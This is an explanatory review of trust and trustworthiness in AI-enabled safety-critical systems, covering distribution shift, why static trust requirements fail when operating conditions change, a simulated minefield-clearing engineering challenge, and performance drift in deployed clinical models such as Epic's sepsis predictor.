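# Trust as a changing property of AI-enabled systems in safety-critical engineering

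## What do trust and trustworthiness mean for an AI-enabled system?

Trust in an AI-enabled system is a person's or organisation's willingness to rely on it when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that reliance for a stated use, in stated conditions and at a stated time. Trust does not always match trustworthiness. A pilot can trust an autopilot that is about to fail, and a radiologist can ignore a scan-reading program that would have caught a tumour. In safety-critical engineering, which deals with systems whose failure can injure or kill people, this mismatch is itself a hazard.

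A system is AI-enabled if it contains at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A typical example is the software that detects pedestrians in a self-driving car's camera images. Nobody can list in advance what such a component will do with every possible image, so engineers judge it largely by its results on test data.

Aviation, road transport, medicine and defence all have bodies that decide whether a system may enter service. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or independent body that a system meets set requirements. The simplest requirement to certify against is a static trust requirement, a fixed level of performance or confidence that a system must show once, before deployment. For example, an automatic braking system might have to detect 99.9% of pedestrians in a standard test. Engineers disagree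 about whether a static requirement is enough for a learned component, partly because of the word "trust".

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers on trust in AI mostly cite one of two definitions. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine. Someone who knows exactly what a machine will do, or who loses nothing if it fails, doesn't need to trust it.

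Lee and See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour it leads to. They borrowed from social psychology the idea that beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to switch it on. How often people use a system is therefore only a rough guide to how much they trust it.

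The other definition (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) combines the two. In its model, a person judges how good the machine is, weighs that against the perceived risk of doing without the machine, and becomes willing or unwilling to rely on it. Its example is a driver who says they trust a navigation system's rush-hour routes but stays on the usual road. The driver has a favourable attitude to the system but is not willing to rely on it. Willingness matters more for safety engineering because it is closer to what people actually do, and Lee and See's attitude is one of its causes. The model also implies that trust can rise for reasons unrelated to the machine. A driver who loses confidence in their own sense of direction becomes more willing to follow the navigation system,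 even if the system has not improved.

Calibrated trust matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See drew it as the diagonal on a graph of a person's trust against the machine's capability. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls below the diagonal and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

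Lee and See added a property they called temporal specificity, which is how closely a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the machine can do. A driver whose trust has low temporal specificity may trust a car's lane-keeping the right amount on average over a year but too much on a foggy night.

### Why trust cannot simply be built in

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) argued that design choices and testing alone cannot build in any important kind of trust, although companies and government advisers often call for developers to "build in" trust. Tate wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government.

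Tate divided trustworthiness into three conditions. When people use the system correctly, it must dependably do its intended job well and dependably avoid doing undesirable things. The people who are supposed to work with it must also dependably use it correctly. A car that drives itself for hours and then needs its bored occupant to take decisive action at once fails the last condition, however good its software is. Tate also cited an earlier generation of computer aids for reading medical images, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in clinics without improving detection.

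Tate then asked whose trust is at issue. An operator needs to rely on the system when that is appropriate and not otherwise, which depends on training, familiarity and interface design as well as on the machine. A regulator needs evidence that justifies a permit. The public may respond to other things. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. That was irrelevant to regulators but might well have reassured passengers. Each of these kinds of trust takes deliberate work beyond design and testing, so a developer cannot simply build it into a product.

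Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger, whose "Trust V" method Tate criticised, hold that developers must work on trust, like quality, from the first concept onwards because they cannot add it later. Tate answered that they were describing trustworthy systems, and that finding out what earns appropriate trust would take much trial and error with customers and users. The two positions are fairly close, since Tate accepts that designers must plan early for how people and machine will work together, and that later changes to training or screens cannot in general fix a bad plan. His argument shows that good design is not sufficient for appropriate trust, but it leaves open how much design can do for trustworthiness.

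Systems engineers have made a similar distinction. The US Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2024) attributed trust to the user and called it "a property of the relationship", while SERC (2025) described trustworthiness as an "intrinsic system property". If Tate's condition about users is right, "intrinsic" is too strong, because the same hardware and software deserve less reliance when untrained operators replace trained ones.

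Tate proposed "assurance" as a clearer goal. A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. An authority compares the confidence it requires, given the risks and benefits, with the confidence the evidence justifies. An assurance case connects the evidence to the decision through a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the subject is safety. For example, the claim that a self-driving car is acceptably safe on city streets might rest on narrower claims about braking, pedestrian detection and handover to the driver, each supported by its own test results.

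### Trustworthy for what, where and when

Tate remarked that early civil engineers could often put up a bridge more easily than they could work out what load it would bear. Modern road bridges often have a posted weight limit, and they show why a statement that something is trustworthy means little unless it specifies the use, the conditions and the date. A bridge may be trustworthy for a three-tonne van but not for a forty-tonne lorry. Another may hold the lorry safely in ordinary weather but not after a flood has washed the riverbed away from its piers. A limit that an engineer calculated thirty years ago is a poor guide once the steel has corroded.

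*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy in a scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario, and as trustworthy overall when it does so in every scenario in its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of operating conditions the system is designed and approved for. Operating conditions are everything around the system that affects how well it works, such as weather, terrain, users and incoming data. The ODD of a driverless taxi might include dry city streets in daylight and exclude snow.

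"Every scenario" is a severe standard because no test programme can cover the endless combinations of light, traffic and behaviour on a city street. The definition also treats trustworthiness as all-or-nothing, whereas calibrated trust means matching trust to a system's level of trustworthiness.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, wrote that level as a function of time, $\tau(t)$. In a toy example, a system has a single commitment, to keep its accuracy above 90%:

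$$
\tau(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if accuracy}(t)\ge 0.9\\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.7\le\text{accuracy}(t)<0.9\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

A system that enters service with 93% accuracy starts with $\tau = 1$. If its accuracy slips to 88%, $\tau$ drops to 0.5, and it returns to 1 if retraining restores the lost accuracy. The steps are so coarse that $\tau$ stays at 1 even when accuracy falls from 99% to 91%, which means nine times as many errors. A realistic function would also have to combine several qualities whose importance depends on the use. Ferrario contrasts intensive care, where doctors need a detailed explanation of a prediction, with spam filtering, where hardly anyone does. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) sorted the qualities into six groups, from robustness and accuracy to accountability, and listed dependence on context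 and change over time among the open research problems.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies the same idea more practically to robotics, setting out six levels of trustworthiness for AI systems with physical bodies. A claim to any level holds only for the system, task, body, operating domain, lines of authority and evidence it was based on. Only the highest level covers systems that stay trustworthy as their tasks, models and surroundings change.

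### Distribution shift

A learned component can become less trustworthy without any change to the component itself. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers trained and tested a model and the data that the model meets in use. Write $x$ for the input, such as an image, and $y$ for the outcome that the model should predict. The probability of meeting a particular pair is

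$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

and different parts of this expression can change.

The distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, can change while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on images of sunny Californian streets may be used in a snowstorm in Boston. The images would look unlike anything in the training data, although what counts as a person has not changed.

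In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, $P(y)$, changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose a screening program flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 90 who are ill and 90 who are not, so half the flagged patients are ill. In a general population where 10 of every 1,000 people are ill, it flags 9 who are ill and 99 who are not, so about one in twelve flagged people is ill. The program is 90% accurate in both settings and would meet a 90% accuracy requirement in either, but a doctor should give each flag far less weight in the general population.

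The relation between input and outcome, $P(y\mid x)$, can also change, which is called concept shift. After a hospital adopts a better treatment, patients may recover with the same readings as earlier patients who died, and a model trained on the old records will overestimate their risk. The readings may look the same as before, so checking only the inputs can miss the problem.

Real changes often combine the three, and some are harmless. Changes matter most when an argument relies on test results. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military uses of civilian research, warns that conditions in the field can differ from those in field tests, which can undermine assurance arguments based on testing alone.

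### Four things that can change

The literature often uses "dynamic trust" to mean any of four different changes. They are easier to tell apart with one example, such as an alarm that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The system's performance can change. The alarm may miss more cases because the hospital now admits different patients, or fewer because engineers have retrained it. Liebherr and colleagues point to repairs and ageing sensors as further causes.

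The evidence about that performance can change separately. The alarm might deteriorate for months before anyone compares its warnings with patients' records, and the comparison then changes the evidence although the alarm stays the same. *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Fettke and Reisig, 2026) distinguishes what happens in the world, what observers record and what a formal model permits. In its example, a retailer's refund department, staff must never decide their own claims. If someone does and the log records it, an observer can spot the violation. If no record exists, the violation has still happened, but the evidence does not change. The paper calls for checks throughout operation, a practice known more generally as continuous assessment, the repeated judgement of trustworthiness using new evidence. Its method needs a precise model of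 permitted behaviour, which a refund department can write down but the designers of a sepsis alarm mostly cannot.

People also differ over what counts as good evidence. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that respondents broadly agreed on what trustworthiness means but disagreed on how to establish it. One respondent, who worked on crew-planning software for airlines, cited results in use and feedback from some 10,000 crew members as evidence, rather than any understanding of the algorithm.

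The level of trust that a task demands can change even when the system and the evidence stay the same. If the sepsis alarm at first only prompts a nurse to check on a patient, and the hospital then lets it order antibiotics directly, the same error rate may no longer be acceptable. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023), on teams of people and robots, treats the demand as a threshold that the team members' trust in one another must reach before a mission can proceed effectively. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) adds that the requirement changes with the mission. It also depends on who is trusting the system. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) calls trustworthiness "not fixed, but context-relative and dynamic" and notes that a commander, a regulator and the public can each need a different amount of it.

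Finally, the trust that people actually have can change. Razin and Alexander describe how it begins with culture, reputation and brand, adjusts with experience, and can collapse after one serious failure. Nurses may stop heeding the sepsis alarm after a week of false warnings, even if its long-run record is good. The adjustment is often uneven, and Liebherr and colleagues cite studies in which users reacted more to falls in reliability than to rises.

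Confusing trust with trustworthiness leads to the wrong remedy. Retraining an alarm won't help if nurses have stopped listening to it, and a reassuring display won't make it more accurate. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) separate the two in a working chatbot. Neither the user's actual trust nor the system's actual trustworthiness can be observed directly, so they keep a running estimate of each, $H_t$ for the human side and $M_t$ for the machine side. The software reports overtrust when $H_t-M_t$ exceeds a set threshold, and undertrust when it falls below the negative of that threshold. In 144 recorded steps across fifteen sessions, they found that the machine-side estimate started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task in hand. A user whose trust matched that estimate would therefore have counted as well calibrated, regardless of how good the chatbot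 was at the task.

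## Can one fixed trust requirement hold in all operating conditions?

The case against a fixed trust requirement starts from the fact that benchmark scores and most acceptance test results are averages over many tasks and conditions. If a learned component works better in some conditions than in others, its overall accuracy depends on how often each condition occurs. This varies with the place, the season and the job, so overall accuracy can change even if the component stays the same.

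Write $a_c$ for the component's accuracy in condition $c$, and $w_c$ for the share of cases in which that condition occurs. The shares add up to 1, and the overall accuracy is

$$A=\sum_c w_c\,a_c.$$

Suppose a detector examines images of the ground and labels each patch as mined or clear. It is right 95% of the time on easy terrain and 57% of the time on hard terrain. If a share $h$ of the patches is hard, then

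$$A=0.95(1-h)+0.57h=0.95-0.38h.$$

An army requires a detector to be 85% accurate and tests it where 20% of the terrain is hard. The detector scores 87.4% and passes. The army then sends it to a region where half the terrain is hard, and its accuracy drops to 76%. It would now fail the same requirement, although its software and its accuracy on each type of terrain haven't changed. Its overall accuracy falls below 85% once hard terrain makes up more than about 26% of the total, but the requirement doesn't state this limit.

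The argument holds only if accuracy differs between conditions and the mix of conditions changes. In the example, overall accuracy drops by 11.4 points, which is the 38-point gap in accuracy between the two kinds of ground multiplied by the 30-point change in the mix. A detector that was right 90% of the time on both kinds of ground would meet the requirement whatever the mix.

An average can mislead even when the mix of operating conditions is as expected, because soldiers on hard ground still have a detector that is wrong 43% of the time, whatever its overall score.

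### The Trusted AI Challenge

The US research centre SERC built a student competition, the Trusted AI Challenge, around a detector with this weakness. The US Army's DEVCOM Armaments Center co-sponsored the challenge, in which university teams designed systems to guide troops through a simulated minefield. Drones survey the ground, an AI model and a human expert estimate where the mines are, and uncrewed ground vehicles clear a path.

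*Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (Beling, 2024) describes a challenge in which teams had to improve the system through better engineering methods rather than better AI models. The organisers supplied the detectors "as-is", and no team could modify or retrain them. The detectors' training conditions did not fully match the mission, so every team faced errors it could not remove. Engineers who buy a component from an outside supplier are often in the same position.

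Accounts of the competition differ on whether six or seven teams took part. SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Engineering Challenge* (2025) counts seven. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Meno and Saliba, 2025) attributes the difference to the University of Arizona, which entered but missed the final phase. The six teams that finished came from the University of Virginia, Virginia Tech, Purdue University, George Washington University, Stevens Institute of Technology and Old Dominion University.

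The competition had three phases. In summer 2024 the teams worked out concepts and trust requirements, using placeholder figures for accuracy. That autumn they put their designs into a simulation. In spring 2025 the organisers added more sensing, more difficult conditions and the possibility of death. To explain the higher stakes, SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Systems Engineering Challenge* (2024) cites studies in which people trusted AI more when the risk seemed low, and another study in which most participants followed a robot guide during a mock fire even though it had already proved unreliable.

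The placeholder figures give the AI detector's accuracy on each square of a ten-by-ten grid. It is between 94% and 96% on 58 squares, between 62% and 73% on 23, and 56% or 57% on the other 19. The average over the whole grid is 81.9%, but no single square is close to that. The detector would average 95.8% for a vehicle driving straight down the right-hand column and 63.4% for one driving down the sixth column. It would therefore meet an 85% requirement on the first route and fail it on the second.

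The organisers later replaced these figures with estimates from test events, held by day and night at two locations. The terrain was rocky, sandy, grassy, wooded or swampy. The organisers also followed an Army field manual when placing the simulated mines, with some in defensive lines that had gaps for safe passage and others scattered at random.

Seven judges assessed the final designs by rating their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with twelve favourable statements on matters such as risk monitoring, quantitative methods and how well a team's methods would transfer to other projects. The organisers discarded each team's highest and lowest scores and, according to Meno and Saliba, counted only judges from the sponsor and industry, to remove academic bias. The scores therefore record what these judges thought of the engineering methods, not speed or mines hit. The choice of judges probably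 mattered, because government judges prioritised explainability and oversight, industry judges practical implementation, and academics innovation and rigour.

### What the teams built

Virginia Tech changed the development process, starting from the V-model, a standard diagram of how engineers develop a system. The left arm of the V runs down from the users' requirements through the system specification to the detailed design of each part. Engineers build the parts at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of the parts and of the assembled system to a final check against the users' requirements. Each test on the right corresponds to a specification at the same height on the left. A static trust requirement fits this diagram because engineers write it at the top left and check it once at the top right.

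The extended V diagram adds explicit trust requirements, design workshops with users, training in when to rely on the system, tests with people in the loop, monitoring of trust during operation, and procedures for repairing trust after a failure. This work continues after delivery, where the ordinary V ends. The diagram shows which activities engineers should plan, but not the accuracy below which troops should stop relying on a detector.

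Purdue's system used a multi-armed bandit to decide how to share the work between the human expert and the AI. This method tries different options and increasingly uses those that have gone well, while still testing those it has hardly tried. The team concluded that the human should take the lead in complex terrain, such as rocky or swampy ground, and the AI on sandy or wooded ground. Outside a simulation, this method can be dangerous because the system has to rely on the worse detector to find out that it is worse. Past results also become a poor guide if the detectors' accuracy changes.

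The University of Virginia, one of the top-performing teams, used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The rewards took account of the distance to the goal, scanning and encounters with hazards. The team added two metrics to show operators how far the system was relying on weak evidence. The first was the accuracy avoidance ratio:

$$\text{AAR}=\frac{\text{moves into squares with detection accuracy below 50\%}}{\text{all moves by the ground vehicle}}$$

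Despite the name, a lower ratio is better. The second metric, surrounding scan confidence, was the average predicted accuracy of the squares scanned around the vehicle. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Life-Critical and High-Risk Environments*, a thesis by team member Durham, describes how the environment affected the AI and the human expert differently, so the software estimated the reliability of each as it ran.

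In the team's simulations, the reinforcement-learning system sent the vehicle into squares with unreliable detection on 41.4% of moves. This share, called the avoidance ratio, was the lowest of the methods compared. The system met 17.4 mines per 100 steps, against 21.6 for the worst method, though at least one other method had a lower average. Its results varied least between runs, but it took about three times as long as the fastest method. An overall accuracy figure for the detector would not have shown how often the vehicle entered squares with unreliable detection. However, the avoidance ratio and the mine count both depend on the accuracy that the software assigns to each square. If those figures are out of date, a vehicle can score well on both metrics while driving into danger.

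Old Dominion's simulation adjusted the AI's confidence scores for terrain and displayed them to the operator before the system acted. Stevens ran thousands of randomised missions (Monte Carlo simulation) and found that its AI-enabled design was more efficient and resilient than human-only operation. The design also kept logs so people could review the AI's decisions after a mission. Before leaving the competition, Arizona had framed the task as the question of how to make reliable intelligent systems from unreliable "intelligent" components, as Cornejo, Salado and colleagues put it.

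*Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, by Singh and Szajnfarber of George Washington University, examines how people and AI should share the work. In an early version of the simulation, the AI assessed a stretch of road in one minute and a human expert took thirty. The AI alone crossed the map in 75.6 minutes on average and hit 0.26 mines per run. Humans alone took 212 minutes and hit none. When a human reviewed the AI's confidence and took over the doubtful cases, the crossing took 101.8 minutes, again with no mines hit. The presentation also gives 137 minutes for humans alone, so the time saved by combining the two is uncertain.

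An arrangement that outperformed others in one set of conditions did not reliably do so in another. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) found that enlarging the map greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others, even when mine density and confidence levels stayed the same. They described the changes across conditions as "not uniform, consistent, or obvious".

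### Sharing the work with a brittle detector

The George Washington researchers followed this up in 2026 with a larger simulation to study brittleness, the tendency of a learned component to fail when conditions differ from those it was trained for. They combined seven ways of classifying roads as mined or clear with three ways of choosing a detour, giving 21 arrangements. In some arrangements the human or the AI classified every road alone, while in others one of them could delegate, approve or override.

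The researchers chose accuracy ranges that made the AI more variable than the human, both within a terrain and between terrains:

| Terrain | Human accuracy | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sandy | 70–80% | 80–85% |
| Swampy | 65–70% | 60–70% |
| Wooded | 65–75% | 55–75% |
| Grassy | 75–85% | 65–75% |
| Rocky | 70–85% | 55–75% |

One experiment changed only the size of the map, from five by five points to fifteen by fifteen, with 5,000 runs at each size. The human became slightly less accurate with every decision, to represent fatigue, and more willing to leave decisions to the AI. Most arrangements hit similar numbers of mines on small maps, but on large maps the results became clearly worse where humans classified every road or had to approve the AI's classifications. A team that divided the roads by terrain, with the human taking grassy and rocky roads and the AI taking the rest, still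 did fairly well.

Even without fatigue, at least one error is more likely on a larger map. If a detector is right about each road 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 77% chance of classifying every road correctly on a route of five roads and a 46% chance on a route of fifteen. A requirement for accuracy per road therefore does not determine the risk of a whole mission.

The other experiment replaced the mixed terrain with a single type. The researchers compared every pair of arrangements to see whether the change affected them differently. Crossing times changed by different amounts in 77% of pairs when the map became entirely sandy, compared with 25% when it became entirely wooded. The researchers counted only differences that were statistically significant and had at least a small effect size. The effect-size requirement is sensible because a large simulation can make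 trivial differences statistically significant.

The team that divided roads by terrain lost its advantage on these maps because there was nothing left to divide. The most stable arrangements were a human working alone and a human who passed doubtful cases to the AI, but neither was the fastest or safest on every terrain. A designer who knows the terrain in advance can choose a specialised arrangement. Otherwise, the designer may prefer one that is never the best but copes with most conditions. In either case, approving the detector alone is not enough, because systems with the same detector can respond very differently to the same change.

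These findings depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The simulated AI and human both reported confidence exactly equal to their accuracy, whereas real image classifiers can report high confidence when they are wrong. A human was always available to take over, and hitting a mine delayed the vehicle but never destroyed it. Fatigue was calculated from a formula rather than measured in people. More realistic assumptions could change which arrangement performs best, although errors would still compound over a longer route.

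The competition as a whole has similar limits. It assumed that accuracy varies with conditions, so it is not independent evidence that fielded systems vary as much. It also did not test whether a static requirement or an alternative would keep more troops safe. SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025) lists evaluation with real operators as future work. The teams did show that engineers can design a system around a detector's weaknesses without changing the detector, at least when they have a table of those weaknesses.

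### Could a better requirement solve the problem?

A defender of static requirements can accept the weighted-average argument and still object that the requirement was badly written. On this view, the army should have required 85% accuracy on easy and hard terrain separately, rather than overall, and prohibited use wherever the detector did not meet that threshold.

This reply works for the conditions on the list. If the required level is $r$ and the detector reaches it in every condition, so that $a_c\ge r$ for every $c$, then

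$$A=\sum_c w_c\,a_c\;\ge\; r\sum_c w_c=r.$$

No mix of those conditions can bring the overall accuracy below $r$. In the example, the detector would fail on hard terrain, so the army could approve it for easy terrain and send human experts to the rest. A requirement could include Purdue's rule for choosing between human and AI in the same way. An operational design domain serves the same purpose.

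A better requirement can also set separate limits for different kinds of error. In a field where one patch in ten contains a mine, a detector that labels every patch "clear" is 90% accurate but finds no mines. A limit on missed mines would rule it out. The weighted-average argument therefore works against requiring a single overall score, but not against every requirement set in advance.

Testing every condition on the list can require many images. If a detector gets 90% of its test images right, engineers need roughly 150 images to show with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is above 85%. Five terrains by day and night make ten conditions, which require about 1,500 images. Adding four kinds of weather and three types of mine makes 120 conditions, which require about 18,000. Engineers can reduce the number by assuming that similar conditions give similar results, but they have to justify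 that assumption.

They can also search for conditions that nobody thought to list. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), on a workshop about AI and systems engineering, recommends "optimization-based falsification", in which software varies the test conditions to look for failures. Each failure it finds can become a new line in the requirement. The same report also calls for testing throughout a system's life. This is a recommendation rather than an experimental result, and Google's Gemini partly generated the summary that contains it.

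However long the list of conditions becomes, the accuracy measured for each one is still an average over narrower conditions. For example, a detector might be right 90% of the time in short grass and 60% in long grass. If two-thirds of the grass in the test is short, the detector scores 80% for "grassy terrain". If all the grass is long by late summer, its accuracy drops to 60%, although the terrain is still grassy. Engineers can split the category by grass length, but accuracy may also differ between wet and dry grass. A conditional requirement is reliable only if accuracy is fairly constant within each category, or if the detector reaches the required level even in the category's worst conditions.

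A requirement can in principle cover conditions that nobody foresaw by prohibiting use in any condition not on its list. This may be the best rule available, but troops can follow it only if they or their equipment can tell when they have left the listed conditions. Flooded ground is easy to recognise, but troops may have no way to tell that they are facing a new type of mine that is harder to see in the images.

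Small mistakes in recognising even the listed conditions can bring the original problem back. Return to the detector that is right 95% of the time on easy terrain and 57% on hard terrain, and suppose the army now uses it only on patches that a terrain classifier labels as easy. The classifier is right about 90% of patches of each kind. If half the terrain is hard, one in ten of the patches it labels as easy is really hard, and the detector's accuracy on the patches labelled easy is 91.2%. If 80% of the terrain is hard, the wrongly labelled share rises:

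$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}\approx 31\%.$$

The detector's accuracy on patches labelled easy is then about 83.3%, below the required 85%. The change in terrain mix has again made the detector fail a requirement it previously met, even though the requirement specifies the right condition and neither the detector nor the terrain classifier has changed.

Accuracy within a listed condition can also change after the test. A scratched lens or a software update can make a detector worse on ground it once handled well. The 85% requirement may still be right, but the old test result no longer shows that the detector meets it.

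The defender's reply supports the fixed level of a static trust requirement much better than it supports checking only once. An army can keep the same 85% standard for twenty years if it has good reasons for that number. A single check is enough only where the conditions are few, easy to recognise and stable, and the system does not change. An inspection camera in a sealed factory cell with constant lighting may come close to this if it is regularly maintained, but a mine detector does not, because the enemy can change the mines.

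## What has happened when conditions changed after deployment?

The minefield competition was based on the assumption that a detector works better in some conditions than in others. Hospitals and robotaxi companies have learned how much conditions affect systems in daily use. Their systems have failed for reasons that are easy to confuse: the surroundings may change, someone may change the software, or the system may meet an existing condition that its developers never tested properly. More thorough testing before deployment could reveal an untested condition, but not a change that hasn't happened yet.

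### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a set level.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It flagged 18% of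 all stays, and about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between Epic's results and his team's to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by recognising cases that doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a doctor had acted.

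This failure could have happened without any change at the hospital, because Epic had tested the model against a definition that did not match what nurses needed to know. The model's performance also varied widely in external tests elsewhere, for which *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) lists AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

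Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to distribution shift. Many patients now had fevers caused by Covid-19 rather than bacterial sepsis, so the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis no longer matched the training data, an example of concept shift. One of the letter's authors chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off.

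Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise came from cancelled operations, which removed healthier patients from the wards. The number of alerts rose by 43%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The fall in patients would have raised the share to about 14% even if the number of alerts had stayed the same.

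The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker on average. There is therefore much better evidence that the alarm became more disruptive than that it became less accurate. The pandemic also cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because the data behind that figure end in October 2019.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patient records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had made this adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. However, the alert level that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital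 that copied another's alert level could miss many more cases or give its nurses too many alerts to handle. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Clinical models followed over time

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to predict which patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied it to the records of 7.2 million veterans, using scores from each December between 2016 and 2020. They treated the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as high-risk, as several of the agency's offices do. In 2016, 18.3% of this group were hospitalized or died within 90 days. The figure did not change significantly up to 2018, but by 2020 it had dropped to 14.3%.

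The model had hardly become worse at ranking patients. In both 2016 and 2020 it flagged about 48% of the veterans who later went into hospital or died. But the share of all veterans with such an outcome had dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. If a model always flags 10% of people and always finds 48% of the cases, the proportion of its flags that are right must fall:

$$\frac{0.48\times0.038}{0.10}\approx 18\%\quad\text{in 2016,}\qquad \frac{0.48\times0.030}{0.10}\approx 14\%\quad\text{in 2020.}$$

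Label shift therefore accounts for almost the whole decline. This may be why Kolla and colleagues saw no improvement when they retrained the model without the inputs that had changed or mattered most. The decline still mattered in practice, because the agency uses the high-risk group to track how many seriously ill veterans receive palliative care, and that group now contained more people who weren't seriously ill.

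In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert levels. Kopanitsa measured how well the models ranked patients by risk (AUC) and how well predicted risks matched actual frequencies (calibration). If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them fall ill. The calibration slope is ideally 1, and a lower slope means the model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low.

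| System | AUC before deployment | AUC after the first six months | Calibration slope before deployment | Calibration slope after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

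Calibration worsened first in the deterioration and sepsis systems. In the first six months, their AUCs fell by only 0.01, while their calibration slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have noticed little change, although the number of patients above a fixed alert level could already have been wrong.

Worse calibration was correlated with missing and late data, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran, but had little connection with changes in patients' ages and other characteristics. The correlation comes from only four anonymous systems in one organisation and does not establish a cause, but it suggests one that a test on complete historical records would miss.

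Two simulations on emergency department records found that a model can still rank patients by their likelihood of admission while its forecasts of bed demand become much less accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years, compared with 0.860 in training, but its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The children's admission model in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) lost some ranking ability, with its AUC falling from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily bed error almost quadrupled, from 2.73 to 10.6.

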